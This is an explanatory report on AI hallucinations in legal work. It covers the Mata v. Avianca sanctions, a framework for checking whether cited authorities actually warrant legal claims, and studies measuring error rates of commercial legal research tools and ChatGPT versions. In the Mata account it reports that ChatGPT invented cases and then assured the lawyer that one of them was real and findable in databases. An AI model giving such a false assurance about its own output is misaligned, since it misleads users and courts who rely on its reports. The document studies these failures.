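# Grounding language models' legal arguments in checkable authorities with formal argumentation

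## What does it take for a legal claim to rest on an authority?

Lawyers support their claims about the law with authorities: statutes, court rules and earlier court decisions that a judge or an opponent can look up. Many lawyers now draft with language models, programs such as ChatGPT that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment from patterns in their training text. A language model can write a fluent legal argument with citations without looking anything up. Researchers in AI and Law have built formal models of legal argument since the 1970s, and some now ask whether these formal models could make a language model base its arguments on authorities that a reader can check.

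*Mata v. Avianca* made the problem famous. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His research subscription gave him little access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) reproduces his prompts, including "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and finds that the chatbot "complied by making them up". The lawyers eventually admitted that six of the decisions did not exist. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, it replied that the case was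 real and that he could find it in the main commercial databases.

Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because they stood by the cases after the court questioned them. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer's legal contentions to be "warranted by existing law" or by a serious argument for changing it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Castel's statement that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

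An invented case is the simplest failure, because anyone who looks for it will find that it doesn't exist. The same filing had subtler defects. Avianca's lawyers told the court that the few cited cases they could find did not support the claims attached to them. Castel also found real decisions, correctly cited, inside the invented *Varghese* opinion. One concerned sanctions for attorney misconduct, another concerned a trustee's power to recover payments from the tax authority, and neither discussed the bankruptcy rule at issue. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database of such incidents had grown to 2,334 cases by November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin's entry for *Mata* in *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation, seven misrepresented cases and a $5,000 penalty.

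*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware ruling of November 2026 about a lawyer who learned that quotations in his brief did not appear in the decisions he had cited. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. Because the cases were real, a check that each one existed would have passed both versions of the brief.

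### Precedent, holdings and citations

A precedent is an earlier court decision that someone relies on to argue how a court should decide a new case. Relying on precedent reflects the idea that courts should treat similar cases alike. In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, the doctrine of *stare decisis* makes this a duty. Courts must follow earlier decisions of the appropriate status, and the decisions of higher courts bind lower ones (Santosh, Ashley and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP*). Lawyers in these systems argue by comparing the facts of the old case with those of the new one. The civil-law systems of continental Europe start from written codes and tend to condense important decisions into general rules of interpretation. How far precedent binds in civil-law systems is disputed. Santosh and colleagues write that these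 systems recognise high-court decisions as having a binding effect, while Linna and Linna (2025), in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, describe a consistent line of such decisions as highly persuasive but not formally binding.

In a binding decision, only the holding (*ratio decidendi*), the rule on which the judges decided the case, binds later courts. The judges' passing remarks are dicta (*obiter dicta*), which later courts may follow or ignore. Suppose judges dismiss an appeal against a government agency because it was late, and mention how they would treat a late appeal between two companies. The rule they applied to the agency case is the holding, and the remark about companies is dictum. Linna and Linna note that courts do not label the two, so readers have to identify the holding themselves.

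The court hearing a case must follow binding authority, while persuasive authority, such as a decision from another state or a respected textbook, can only influence it. A precedent can lose its authority if a court overrules it by rejecting its rule, or if a legislature changes the statute on which it rested.

A citation shows the reader where to look. "174 F.3d 366, 371-72" refers to pages 371 and 372 of the decision that starts on page 366 of volume 174 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. The last two page numbers are the pinpoint citation, which narrows a checker's search to a page or two. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a test of automatic citation checking, the model's prompt includes text from the cited document or from the pinpointed pages. But a precise citation doesn't prove that the decision exists. This one was used in *Mata* for *Miller v. United Airlines*, one of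 the six decisions that did not exist.

Researchers call the output that misled Schwartz a hallucination, meaning text that is false or that the model's sources do not support, though definitions vary between studies. Misgrounding is a narrower term for citing a real source for a claim it does not support. The usual technical remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches for documents that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. This makes the cited documents more likely to exist, but the model can still misstate what they establish and for whom.

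### Thirty days or sixty?

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give an example in which the cited rule is real but the answer is wrong. A person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the time limit for an appeal is 30 days, and is told that it is, under Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule does set a 30-day limit for civil appeals. But the text, as printed in the Fourth Circuit's *Federal and Local Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2026), qualifies the limit with the words "except as provided in" and a list of other provisions. One of them, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), allows any party 60 days if the United States or one of its agencies is a party. The Department is such an agency, so the 60-day limit applies.

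In a fuller version of the example, the court enters judgment on May 1, 2026, so the 60 days end on June 30. Someone who read the 30-day answer on June 10 would wrongly conclude that the right to appeal had expired, when nearly three weeks remained.

A citation therefore has to pass several checks. The source must exist, which a database lookup can usually settle. It must also support the claim, which Hicks recommends checking by reading the cited case carefully. The 30-day answer passes the first check and part of the second, since the rule sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases.

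A legal claim rests on an authority only if the source applies to the facts at hand and in the relevant jurisdiction. For statutes and rules, this means checking the exceptions against the facts. Precedents are harder because counting similarities between cases is not enough. Linna and Linna point out that a precedent binds only if the two cases share the legally relevant facts, and that identifying those facts requires a judgment about the principle behind the decision.

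The source must also still be good law. In *United States v. Ronald Conner* (2018), a federal appeals court concluded that an earlier holding about the 60-day rule, from the 1999 case *Brumfield*, "cannot stand" after changes made in 2011 to the appeal rule and the statute behind it. The U.S. Congress' *Appeal Time Clarification Act of 2011* confirms that all parties have 60 days to appeal when the United States, its agency or its officer is among them. A brief that relied on *Brumfield* today could quote the opinion accurately and still misstate the law. Lawyers guard against this with citators, services that track how later courts have treated a decision.

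Last, the source must have the force that the writer claims for it. The Fourth Circuit's *Lee v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2009) dismissed a late appeal under the 60-day limit, so it is on point for the person who sued the Department. But *Lee* is an unpublished opinion, and it carries a notice that such opinions "are not binding precedent in this circuit". A lawyer who presented *Lee* as controlling would state the deadline correctly but overstate the case's authority. *A Short Survey of Viewing Large Language Models in Legal Aspect* (2023) makes the general point that a source may literally support a proposition yet lack the status or scope of controlling authority.

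Lawyers' formal duties do not always go this far. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions that one state recently changed its court rules to require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The 30-day answer meets both requirements if they are read narrowly.

### Warrant as a relation between three things

Taranukhin and Shwartz combine these checks into one definition of warrant, a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a (or a marker of its absence) and a legal context k. The context includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date, the stage of the proceedings and the kind of user. The relation holds when the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current on that date and has the status the answer gives it.

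The third term distinguishes warrant from an ordinary test of whether a source supports a sentence. Suppose the claim is "you have 30 days to appeal" and the authority is Rule 4(a)(1)(A). Warrant holds if the opponent is a private company but fails if the opponent is the Department, even though the claim and the source are the same. A checker given only the sentence and the cited passage cannot tell the two situations apart.

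The definition applies only to consequential claims, those whose truth or falsity could plausibly change what the user does, such as a statement about a deadline, a right or a choice of court. Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight ways an answer can fail. Six correspond to the checks above: a source that does not exist, a real source that does not support the claim, a misstated status, the wrong jurisdiction, outdated law, and neglect of the stage the case has reached. The other two concern how the system responds. It may build on a false assumption in the user's question, or give confident advice when authority is missing or conflicting or when it lacks the facts.

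They propose seven labels for the link between a claim and its source. In the table, the examples for the first four labels apply their rules to the appeal case, and those for the last three follow illustrations they give.

| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support | The source states the claim and the facts meet its conditions | Rule 4(a)(1)(B), for "a party to a case against a federal agency has 60 days" |
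| Inferential support | The claim follows from the source by an explicit legal step | The same rule, for "you have 60 days", with the step that the Department is a federal agency |
| Partial support | The source supports only a narrower claim or one element | Rule 4(a)(1)(A), for "your appeal is due in 30 days" |
| Contradiction | The source refutes the claim | Rule 4(a)(1)(B), for "the deadline is the same whoever the opponent is" |
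| No address | The source is on topic but silent on the claim | An agency's general page about appeals, for this user's deadline |
| Out of scope | The source is legally inapplicable | A California trial order, for a housing dispute in British Columbia |
| Unsettled | Valid sources conflict, or none controls | A new question of interpretation on which courts have split |

The framework requires authority but still leaves room to argue for positions that the law has not yet adopted, which is much of legal work. A losing argument can be warranted if it states current law accurately, presents the proposed extension as an argument and discloses contrary authority. An argument that presents an analogy or a dissent as controlling law is not warranted. Rule 11 similarly accepts serious arguments for changing the law.

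Whether a claim has warrant is also separate from whether the system responded well. A program that refuses every question makes no unwarranted claims, but it doesn't help someone with a deadline. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore score the response separately, on whether it should have answered, narrowed the claim, asked for a missing fact, warned, corrected a mistake or declined.

In a small pilot of the scheme, they wrote three short answers by hand for each of six prompts: one that applied a default rule, one that refused broadly, and one that gave only what the authorities licensed. They extracted 42 pairs of claim and authority from the 18 answers. All 18 passed on existence and topical relevance, but five of the six default answers failed on warrant. One applied the abortion-law test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court has since overruled. The only default answer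 that passed gave the 30-day rule to someone who had sued a private company. The six refusals passed on warrant for the little they asserted, but all failed as responses.

Taranukhin and Shwartz designed the prompts to provoke the failures and wrote the answers themselves, so the results test the labels but cannot indicate how often real products go wrong. The perfect score on existence is also partly due to the pilot's definition, under which any output without a fabricated source passes. The default answer to a question about an unheated apartment passes even though it gives a 30-day deadline and names no source. The pilot does establish that a citation check and a warrant check can give opposite verdicts on the same answer. The framework's value depends on whether this happens often with real outputs, and Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that their case would weaken if it rarely did. They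 estimate that a first benchmark of 250 prompts would take roughly 125 to 250 hours of expert time, with legal review of the labels for high-risk claims. Where the law remains contested, they would have annotators record the disagreement.

Defining warrant doesn't tell a program how to achieve it. Researchers in AI and Law propose that a system assemble its argument from explicit parts, such as factors (typical fact patterns that favour one side) and argument schemes (templates for common kinds of argument), and name the source for every claim. Santosh and colleagues want to combine this approach with language models, which could do some of the laborious work of structuring legal knowledge. They also point to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's older model of argument, which has a separate place for the authority behind each inference. In a structure like that, a missing source would be easy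 to see. But a system could still cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) in place of the correct rule, so the proposal has to be judged on whether the structure also makes it easier to find out that the named source is the wrong one.

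## How often do AI legal research tools get the law or its sources wrong?

The most detailed published test of commercial legal research tools found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of their answers, depending on the product. The researchers ran the test in 2024 on questions they designed to be difficult, and the vendors have since replaced the products. Later studies cover other systems and count other kinds of error, so we can't compare the results to see whether error rates have risen or fallen.

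Early studies tested chatbots that answered from memory. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, drew random samples of cases from every level of the US federal courts and asked four language models direct questions about them, such as whether a case existed or what it had decided. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was inconsistent with the legal facts. ChatGPT 4 hallucinated on 58% of the questions and Meta's Llama 2 on 88%. The models did better on newer and better-known cases. The study did not cover tools that search a legal database before answering, as the products sold to lawyers do.

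### Three research products in 2024

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have long dominated legal research in the United States, launched AI legal research tools between October 2023 and January 2024. Both companies promoted retrieval-augmented generation as a remedy for hallucination. A Thomson Reuters executive said the technique "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three of the companies' products.

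Lexis+ AI had access to LexisNexis's full collection of cases, statutes, rules and commentary. AI-Assisted Research was a similar tool for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, drew only on practice articles by the company's in-house lawyers. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Westlaw's tool appeared to run on. They gave GPT-4 no database and instructed it to answer precisely and cite case law.

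Of the 202 questions, 80 were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation material. Another 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a point on which the law had changed, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 rested on a false premise. One of these asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running them, so that nobody could accuse them of keeping only the ones the products got wrong.

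They then graded every answer by hand, first for correctness and then for its sources. Any factual inaccuracy made an answer incorrect, while a partial answer without errors counted as correct. A correct answer was "grounded" if its key statements cited relevant and valid legal documents, "misgrounded" if it cited a source that did not support the statement or did not apply, and "ungrounded" if it cited nothing. For example, an answer stating that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right, but misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, even though the statement is true and the case exists.

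Magesh and colleagues call an answer a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. They call it accurate if it is both correct and grounded, and incomplete if it is a refusal or ungrounded. Their definition of hallucination covers much of what Taranukhin and Shwartz mean by a failure of warrant. A citation to an overruled decision, or to one from the wrong jurisdiction, counts as a hallucination even if the decision exists and contains the words attributed to it.

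The grading involved some judgment. A fourth evaluator graded a sample of 48 answers without seeing the first grades and gave 85.4% of them the same final label. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.77, a level researchers usually regard as substantial.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
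| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | more than 1 in 6 |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three products, but part of their advantage came from answering less. Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI gave fewer direct answers than GPT-4, and the answers they did give were not significantly more trustworthy. The rates in the table imply that, excluding incomplete answers, about 44% of answers from Westlaw's tool contained a hallucination, as did nearly half of those from Ask Practical Law AI and about 21% of those from Lexis+ AI.

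Westlaw's tool was also at a disadvantage because it gave longer answers, which take longer to check and were scored as hallucinations if they contained a single false statement. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

The products did best on questions with false premises. One such question wrongly assumed that a six-year time limit applied to certain retaliation claims under the False Claims Act. The Supreme Court had found the statute ambiguous on this point, and Congress later amended it to settle the matter. Lexis+ AI explained the mistake and cited the amended statute. Hallucination rates were high on general research questions and slightly higher on questions about particular jurisdictions or changes in the law.

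Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions because those are the ones that need research, and only the vendors know what lawyers actually ask. They therefore do not present these rates as an estimate of how often the products failed in ordinary use. But a hallucination on one hard question in six is strong evidence against marketing claims that a product has got rid of hallucinations.

The vendors' responses depended partly on what they meant by "hallucination". LexisNexis released a second-generation product after the tests and wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". In that narrow sense, a citation is free of hallucination if the link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet this standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question. At Thomson Reuters, one executive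 had seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes or regulations, while another had meant any plausible response that was completely false. The company refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research and granted it after the team had released its first results, so the Westlaw queries date from late May 2024 and the others from March and April.

### What went wrong in the answers

The researchers inferred the probable source of each error by comparing the answer with the retrieved documents, which all three products displayed. They could not see exactly which passages had reached the model, so the causes below are informed guesses. The columns do not add up to 100% because a wrong answer could have several causes.

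| Contributing cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The answer relied on a source that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misreasoned from its sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

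The shares rest on small numbers. Seventeen percent of 202 questions is about 34 answers, so the 6% for Lexis+ AI represents about two.

Lexis+ AI's errors came mostly from the search. When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal law, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated term. Ask Practical Law AI made a similar error on a bar exam question about negligence, in which an airline wanted a court to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The tool retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

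Other errors came from real sources that did not apply. Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule with a case about tax court deadlines. It also described a California decision, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.*

Westlaw's tool often retrieved documents that looked relevant, but the model misread them. It stated that in *Doo v. Packwood* a court had found a restriction on running a grocery store potentially unenforceable, when the appeal court had reversed that finding. In another answer it said that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, but the cited passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. It also stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court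 can do.

The Westlaw tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, which made the error harder to find. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system added citations after writing the text and left out any decision that Westlaw's citator had flagged as bad law. If so, a filter meant to keep out bad law removed only the citation, leaving the rule in the answer without the source a reader would need to check it.

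Better search might have prevented many of the errors in Lexis+ AI. It would have helped less with Westlaw's tool, which often found useful documents but got their content wrong. Citing a source did not prevent such errors, since the tool cited *Doo v. Packwood* and still stated the opposite of its holding.

### Research tools against lawyers

Unlike the Stanford-led test, which had no human comparison, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compares four AI products with practising lawyers on 200 questions about US law. Large law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. Three of the products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, are specialised legal research tools, and the fourth is ChatGPT with web search. Vals AI collected the products' answers in July 2025. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI. At least two graders, all lawyers or law librarians, scored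 each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

Accuracy made up 50% of the score, authoritativeness (whether the answer cited relevant and valid sources) 40%, and clear presentation 10%. The four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal tools scored 78% to 81% and ChatGPT scored 80%. On authoritativeness, the legal tools averaged six points more than ChatGPT. All four products beat the lawyers on each of the three criteria.

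Graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy and up to three for sources, with partial credit for flawed answers, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 20% of the answers were wrong. An answer could earn two of the three points for sources while citing law that a legislature had since amended or replaced. A correct and clearly written answer with no citations would still earn 60% overall. A missing answer and a wrong answer both scored zero for accuracy, whereas Magesh and colleagues recorded refusals separately. The report's scores therefore rank the products but do not show how often a lawyer would have encountered a false statement or a citation that did not support the claim it was attached to.

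The lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question, mainly where an answer depended on context, several jurisdictions or judgment. One question asked whether California law provides certain remedies "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers recognised that it concerned the sale of securities and scored 100%. The AI products, some of which took it for a question about real estate, scored between 3% and 80%. But the lawyers' lead was usually small, averaging nine points on the individual questions where they scored higher. The AI products had the higher average score on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points.

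Some of that gap reflects the lawyers' tendency to write short, direct answers, which often lost points for leaving out elements of the reference answer. The lawyers did, however, have fewer zero scores than the AI products. On whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organisations, the lawyers scored 18% for a brief reply that cited a weak authority and did not explain the exceptions, while the AI products scored at least 80% for detailed replies.

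The test may also have been easier than real research because each question came with an instruction about where to look, such as "Search California primary law to answer this question", so the products did not have to identify the right jurisdiction. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average, though ChatGPT's did not drop.

Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. Vals AI invited the most widely used research vendors and let participants withdraw before publication. It says the vendors that had signed up for legal research in its previous study chose not to be included in this one, but doesn't name them. The results therefore cover only companies that were willing to have their scores published, at least one of which is a Vals AI customer. The results still suggest that by mid-2025 good AI tools could match or beat unaided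 lawyers on many self-contained research questions.

### Invented citations from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1

Invented case citations are the simplest error and the easiest to count. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how often eight successive versions of ChatGPT produced them. They worked backwards from real court filings that contained AI hallucinations to prompts that could have produced them. One prompt asks for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation against waiving a poor plaintiff's court fees, with relevant cases. Each model received the same 92 prompts, and together they produced more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers checked all of them in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

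They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. One citation gave "995 F.2d 348" for a case called *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*. That volume and page do contain a decision, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

The rate was around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models. It fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). All eight models had at some time been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so they are the ones litigants without a lawyer were most likely to use.

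These are shares of citations, while the rates for the commercial products are shares of answers, which makes a large difference. The models averaged about 11 citations per document. If errors fell independently, a document with ten citations would contain at least one bad one about 12% of the time at the 1.23% rate and about 49% of the time at the 6.57% rate. Errors may cluster in some documents, which would lower both figures. Newer models also cited more cases per document than older models did, and less famous cases, so checking their citations takes more work even at the same error rate.

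Liu and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound, because their test does not catch a real case cited for a point it does not support. They do not mention whether the models could search the web, which makes the later rise hard to interpret, since recalling citations from training is a different task from looking them up. The newest model they tested, GPT-5.1, is also no longer current. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) already tests a GPT-6 model, though on choosing the right holding from a list and not on drafting or research. The experiment by Liu and colleagues is good evidence that a newer model does not automatically invent fewer citations, but it does not measure the current rate.

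### Why a count of court cases is not an error rate

Charlotin's database of court matters involving AI hallucinations is the best-known sign that the problem persists. It listed 2,203 matters by October 2026. According to Demir's breakdown, 1,264 of them (57%) dated from 2026 alone, and in 933 (42%) someone had cited a real authority for a proposition that it did not support. Such misgrounding is therefore common even among the errors that come to light in court.

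Professional tools and law firm policies have not prevented such cases. Demir mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person behind several filings conceded that legal propositions in them came from one of Westlaw's AI products and had not been checked. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which a federal court in Mississippi decided in June 2026. A lawyer filed documents containing hallucinations even though the law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output. The court ordered the lawyer to attend training on AI tools. Williams does not name the tool involved.

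Courts have responded with heavier penalties and new rules. Liu and colleagues quote a judge who wrote in 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Appeal courts now impose fees and fines and refer lawyers to the bar for discipline. In New York, a model rule that judges may adopt requires everyone who files AI-assisted documents to review them carefully and ensure they contain no fabricated cases or statutes. A Texas proposal would go further and require signers to vouch that quotations and holdings are not fabricated either.

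We can't tell from the database's growth whether the tools are getting worse. Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI, so we can't turn the count into an error rate. If a tool's error rate halved while four times as many people used it, the number of bad filings would double. Use has grown. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which text that detection software flagged as AI-generated rose from roughly 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026.

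The database also counts only errors that someone noticed. Invented cases are easy to expose, but noticing an overstated holding requires reading the decision closely, so the 42% share probably understates how common misgrounding is among AI errors in filings. Mistakes that lawyers correct before filing are not counted, so every entry reflects at least two failures, one by the tool and one by the person who should have checked its output. The database shows what kinds of error get past lawyers and litigants, but it cannot be used to compare products.

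### The missing test of current products

Williams surveyed the published research in 2026 and concluded that there is not enough evidence to decide how far to rely on a legal AI tool. The survey discusses the studies by Dahl, Magesh and Liu and their colleagues, and a fourth by Salinas and colleagues. In the fourth, law professors compared AI answers to contract law questions with other professors' answers and generally preferred the AI's. The professors judged which answer was better for students, and the study did not check the answers against a known standard. Of the four, only the study by Magesh and colleagues tested commercial research products for errors, and its queries date from spring 2024. Williams does not discuss the Vals AI report, which is more recent but leaves out the two largest vendors. The survey lists no independent test of the research products that LexisNexis and Thomson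 Reuters sold in 2026.

Even up-to-date error rates would answer only part of the question. Williams argues that a lawyer needs to know how often a tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Existing studies measure how often errors occur for a few tools and tasks, but not how serious the errors are or how easily reviewers detect them. Omissions are especially hard to detect because, unlike a false quotation, a missing controlling case leaves nothing in the brief to check. The lawyer may have to redo the research to find it.

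Williams contrasts this with electronic discovery, in which software sorts a fixed collection of documents by relevance to a lawsuit. People can label a sample to estimate the share of relevant documents the software found, and courts have accepted these measurements for more than a decade. A generated brief is harder to assess because every brief is different and a full check can take as much work as writing it. Courts also tolerate some missed documents in discovery, but a single invented case in a brief can bring sanctions, so average performance may be the wrong standard.

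The lack of evidence affects how much lawyers must check. A 2024 ethics opinion from the American Bar Association lets them verify less if earlier testing of a tool gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Without such testing for the tool and task, a lawyer must either check everything, which uses up much of the time the tool saved, or accept a risk of unknown size.

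## Why is retrieving real documents not enough?

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a language model real documents, but it usually chooses them by how closely their text resembles the question. Resemblance is a poor guide to whether a source applies to the facts, is still in force or binds the court. Supplying the documents also doesn't prevent the model from making claims they don't support.

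### From the question to a cited answer

A typical system first splits its documents into short pieces, so that a search can return a passage instead of a whole statute or opinion. The split can separate a provision from the words that give it effect. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (De Martim, 2026) gives an example from Article 150 of Brazil's constitution. One item names "religious entities and temples of any cult", but the rule that governments may not tax them comes from the opening of the article and an intermediate item. A badly placed split in the federal appeal rule could likewise leave the 30-day limit in one piece and the 60-day period for cases against the government in another.

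Longer pieces of text keep more context. In *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) tested lengths from 1,024 to 8,192 characters on Canadian court decisions. Longer pieces generally gave better search results but also brought in more irrelevant text. Length does not help when an exception or definition is in a different article.

An embedding model then converts each piece into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to pieces with similar meanings. The system converts the question in the same way and looks for the closest pieces. This is hard with legal documents because many share the same standard wording. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, searched 362 documents containing nondisclosure agreements, and over 95% of the results came from the wrong document. When they asked about an agreement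 with a company called Evelozcity, for example, the search returned the heading of another company's agreement. Adding a short summary of the whole document to each piece roughly halved the rate of wrong documents across their tests, which covered contracts and privacy policies but no case law.

Similar wording may also explain why Lexis+ AI confused the "moral wrong doctrine" with "moral turpitude". Successive versions of the same law cause a related problem. Brazil added a right to housing to Article 6 of its constitution in 2000, so a system needs the older text to tell whether the right existed in 1999. But de Martim points out that the versions share most of their words, so similarity alone gives no reason to prefer the correct one.

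Next, the system ranks the candidates and keeps the best few. Finding a large set of candidates is fairly easy, but narrowing it down is much harder. In a competition task described in *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026), systems had to identify the earlier cases cited in a Canadian judgment whose references had been removed. Two searches that each returned 1,000 candidates together found 99.1% of the cited cases. The system then had to narrow these candidates down to five.

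Ranking can go wrong even when a result is on the right subject. One question in the test by Zhao and colleagues came from someone whose former partner kept entering their home. Two of the systems returned a case about police entering a murder suspect's home. Both involve entering a home without permission, but the parties' roles and the legal issues differ.

The system places the highest-ranked pieces in the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. The model cannot account for an exception that the search left out. If the pieces lack their court, date and later history, the model also has little basis for telling a binding decision from a persuasive one, or a majority opinion from a dissent. Even with the right piece, it can make a claim broader than its source, as in the 30-day answer about the Department of Veterans Affairs.

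Systems that cite documents produce the citations either after the text or along with it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several designs. Some systems write an answer and then search for documents that support it. Others write from retrieved documents but run a separate search to find citations. In both designs, the citation shows where a reader can find support but does not record where the statement came from. In a third design, the model produces citations along with the answer, so they can reflect the sources it used but are not guaranteed to.

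### When the right source shares few words with the question

Lawyers often need a rule whose wording has little in common with their client's story. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) presents two tests of this problem. Bar Exam QA pairs about 3,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on a short fictional dispute, with passages that help answer them. A retrieval system has to find the right passage among roughly 857,000. Housing Statute QA has 6,853 yes-or-no questions about state housing law and 1.8 million statutes, although each search covers only the relevant state or territory.

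One bar exam question concerns Pauline, a prominent activist, and a newspaper that printed old rumours about who her father was. She sues for invasion of privacy, and the question assumes the rumours are true. The passage she needs lists the defences to a claim for disclosing private facts and explains that truth is not one of them. It doesn't mention newspapers, activists or rumours about a birth.

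Zheng and colleagues scored the word overlap between each question and its correct passage from 0 to 1, giving more weight to rare words. They then measured recall, the share of correct passages that appeared in the first ten results. The table compares their tests with a set of general-knowledge questions and two older legal tests built from citations in judgments.

| Test | Word overlap | Recall, keyword search | Recall, embedding search |
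|---|---|---|---|
| Bar Exam QA | 0.07 | 5% | 7% |
| Housing Statute QA | 0.09 | 41% | 51% |
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 0.27 | 40% | 69% |
| COLIEE (Canadian case citations) | 0.27 | 38% | 33% |
| CLERC (US case citations) | 0.26 | 12% | 7% |

The housing figures count a search as successful if it finds at least one of the relevant statutes. If it has to find all of them, recall drops to 18% for keyword search and 24% for embedding search. Results on CLERC are poor even though overlap is high, so low overlap is not the only difficulty. But a test built from judges' citations can make legal search look easier than it is, because a judge who cites a case often summarises its rule in similar words.

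Some reasoning before the search helps. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 identify the legal issue in each question and state the rule that probably governed it, then added this text to the query. Keyword recall on the bar exam questions rose from 5% to 11%. But the search then depends partly on the model's guess about the law, which may be wrong. When they instead asked GPT-3.5 to answer Pauline's question step by step, it wrote that truth was a valid defence, the opposite of what the correct passage says.

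Recall figures can also be misleading, because a legal question can have more than one good source. When legal experts reviewed search results for 30 of the Canadian questions, they found relevant decisions missing from the original answer key. Such benchmarks can therefore penalise a system for finding a usable authority.

### Do models notice that a precedent has been overruled?

When a court overrules a precedent, the text of the old opinion stays the same. The opinion can still rank first for a question that matches its wording, and a reader can't tell from the text that it has been overruled. For example, a search about the 60-day appeal rule could easily rank *Brumfield*, the outdated decision, near the top. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search tool that covers past briefs and internal guidance instead of all case law, partly for this reason. It cites an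 estimate that appeal courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. Commercial databases track such changes, but detecting them automatically is still an open research problem.

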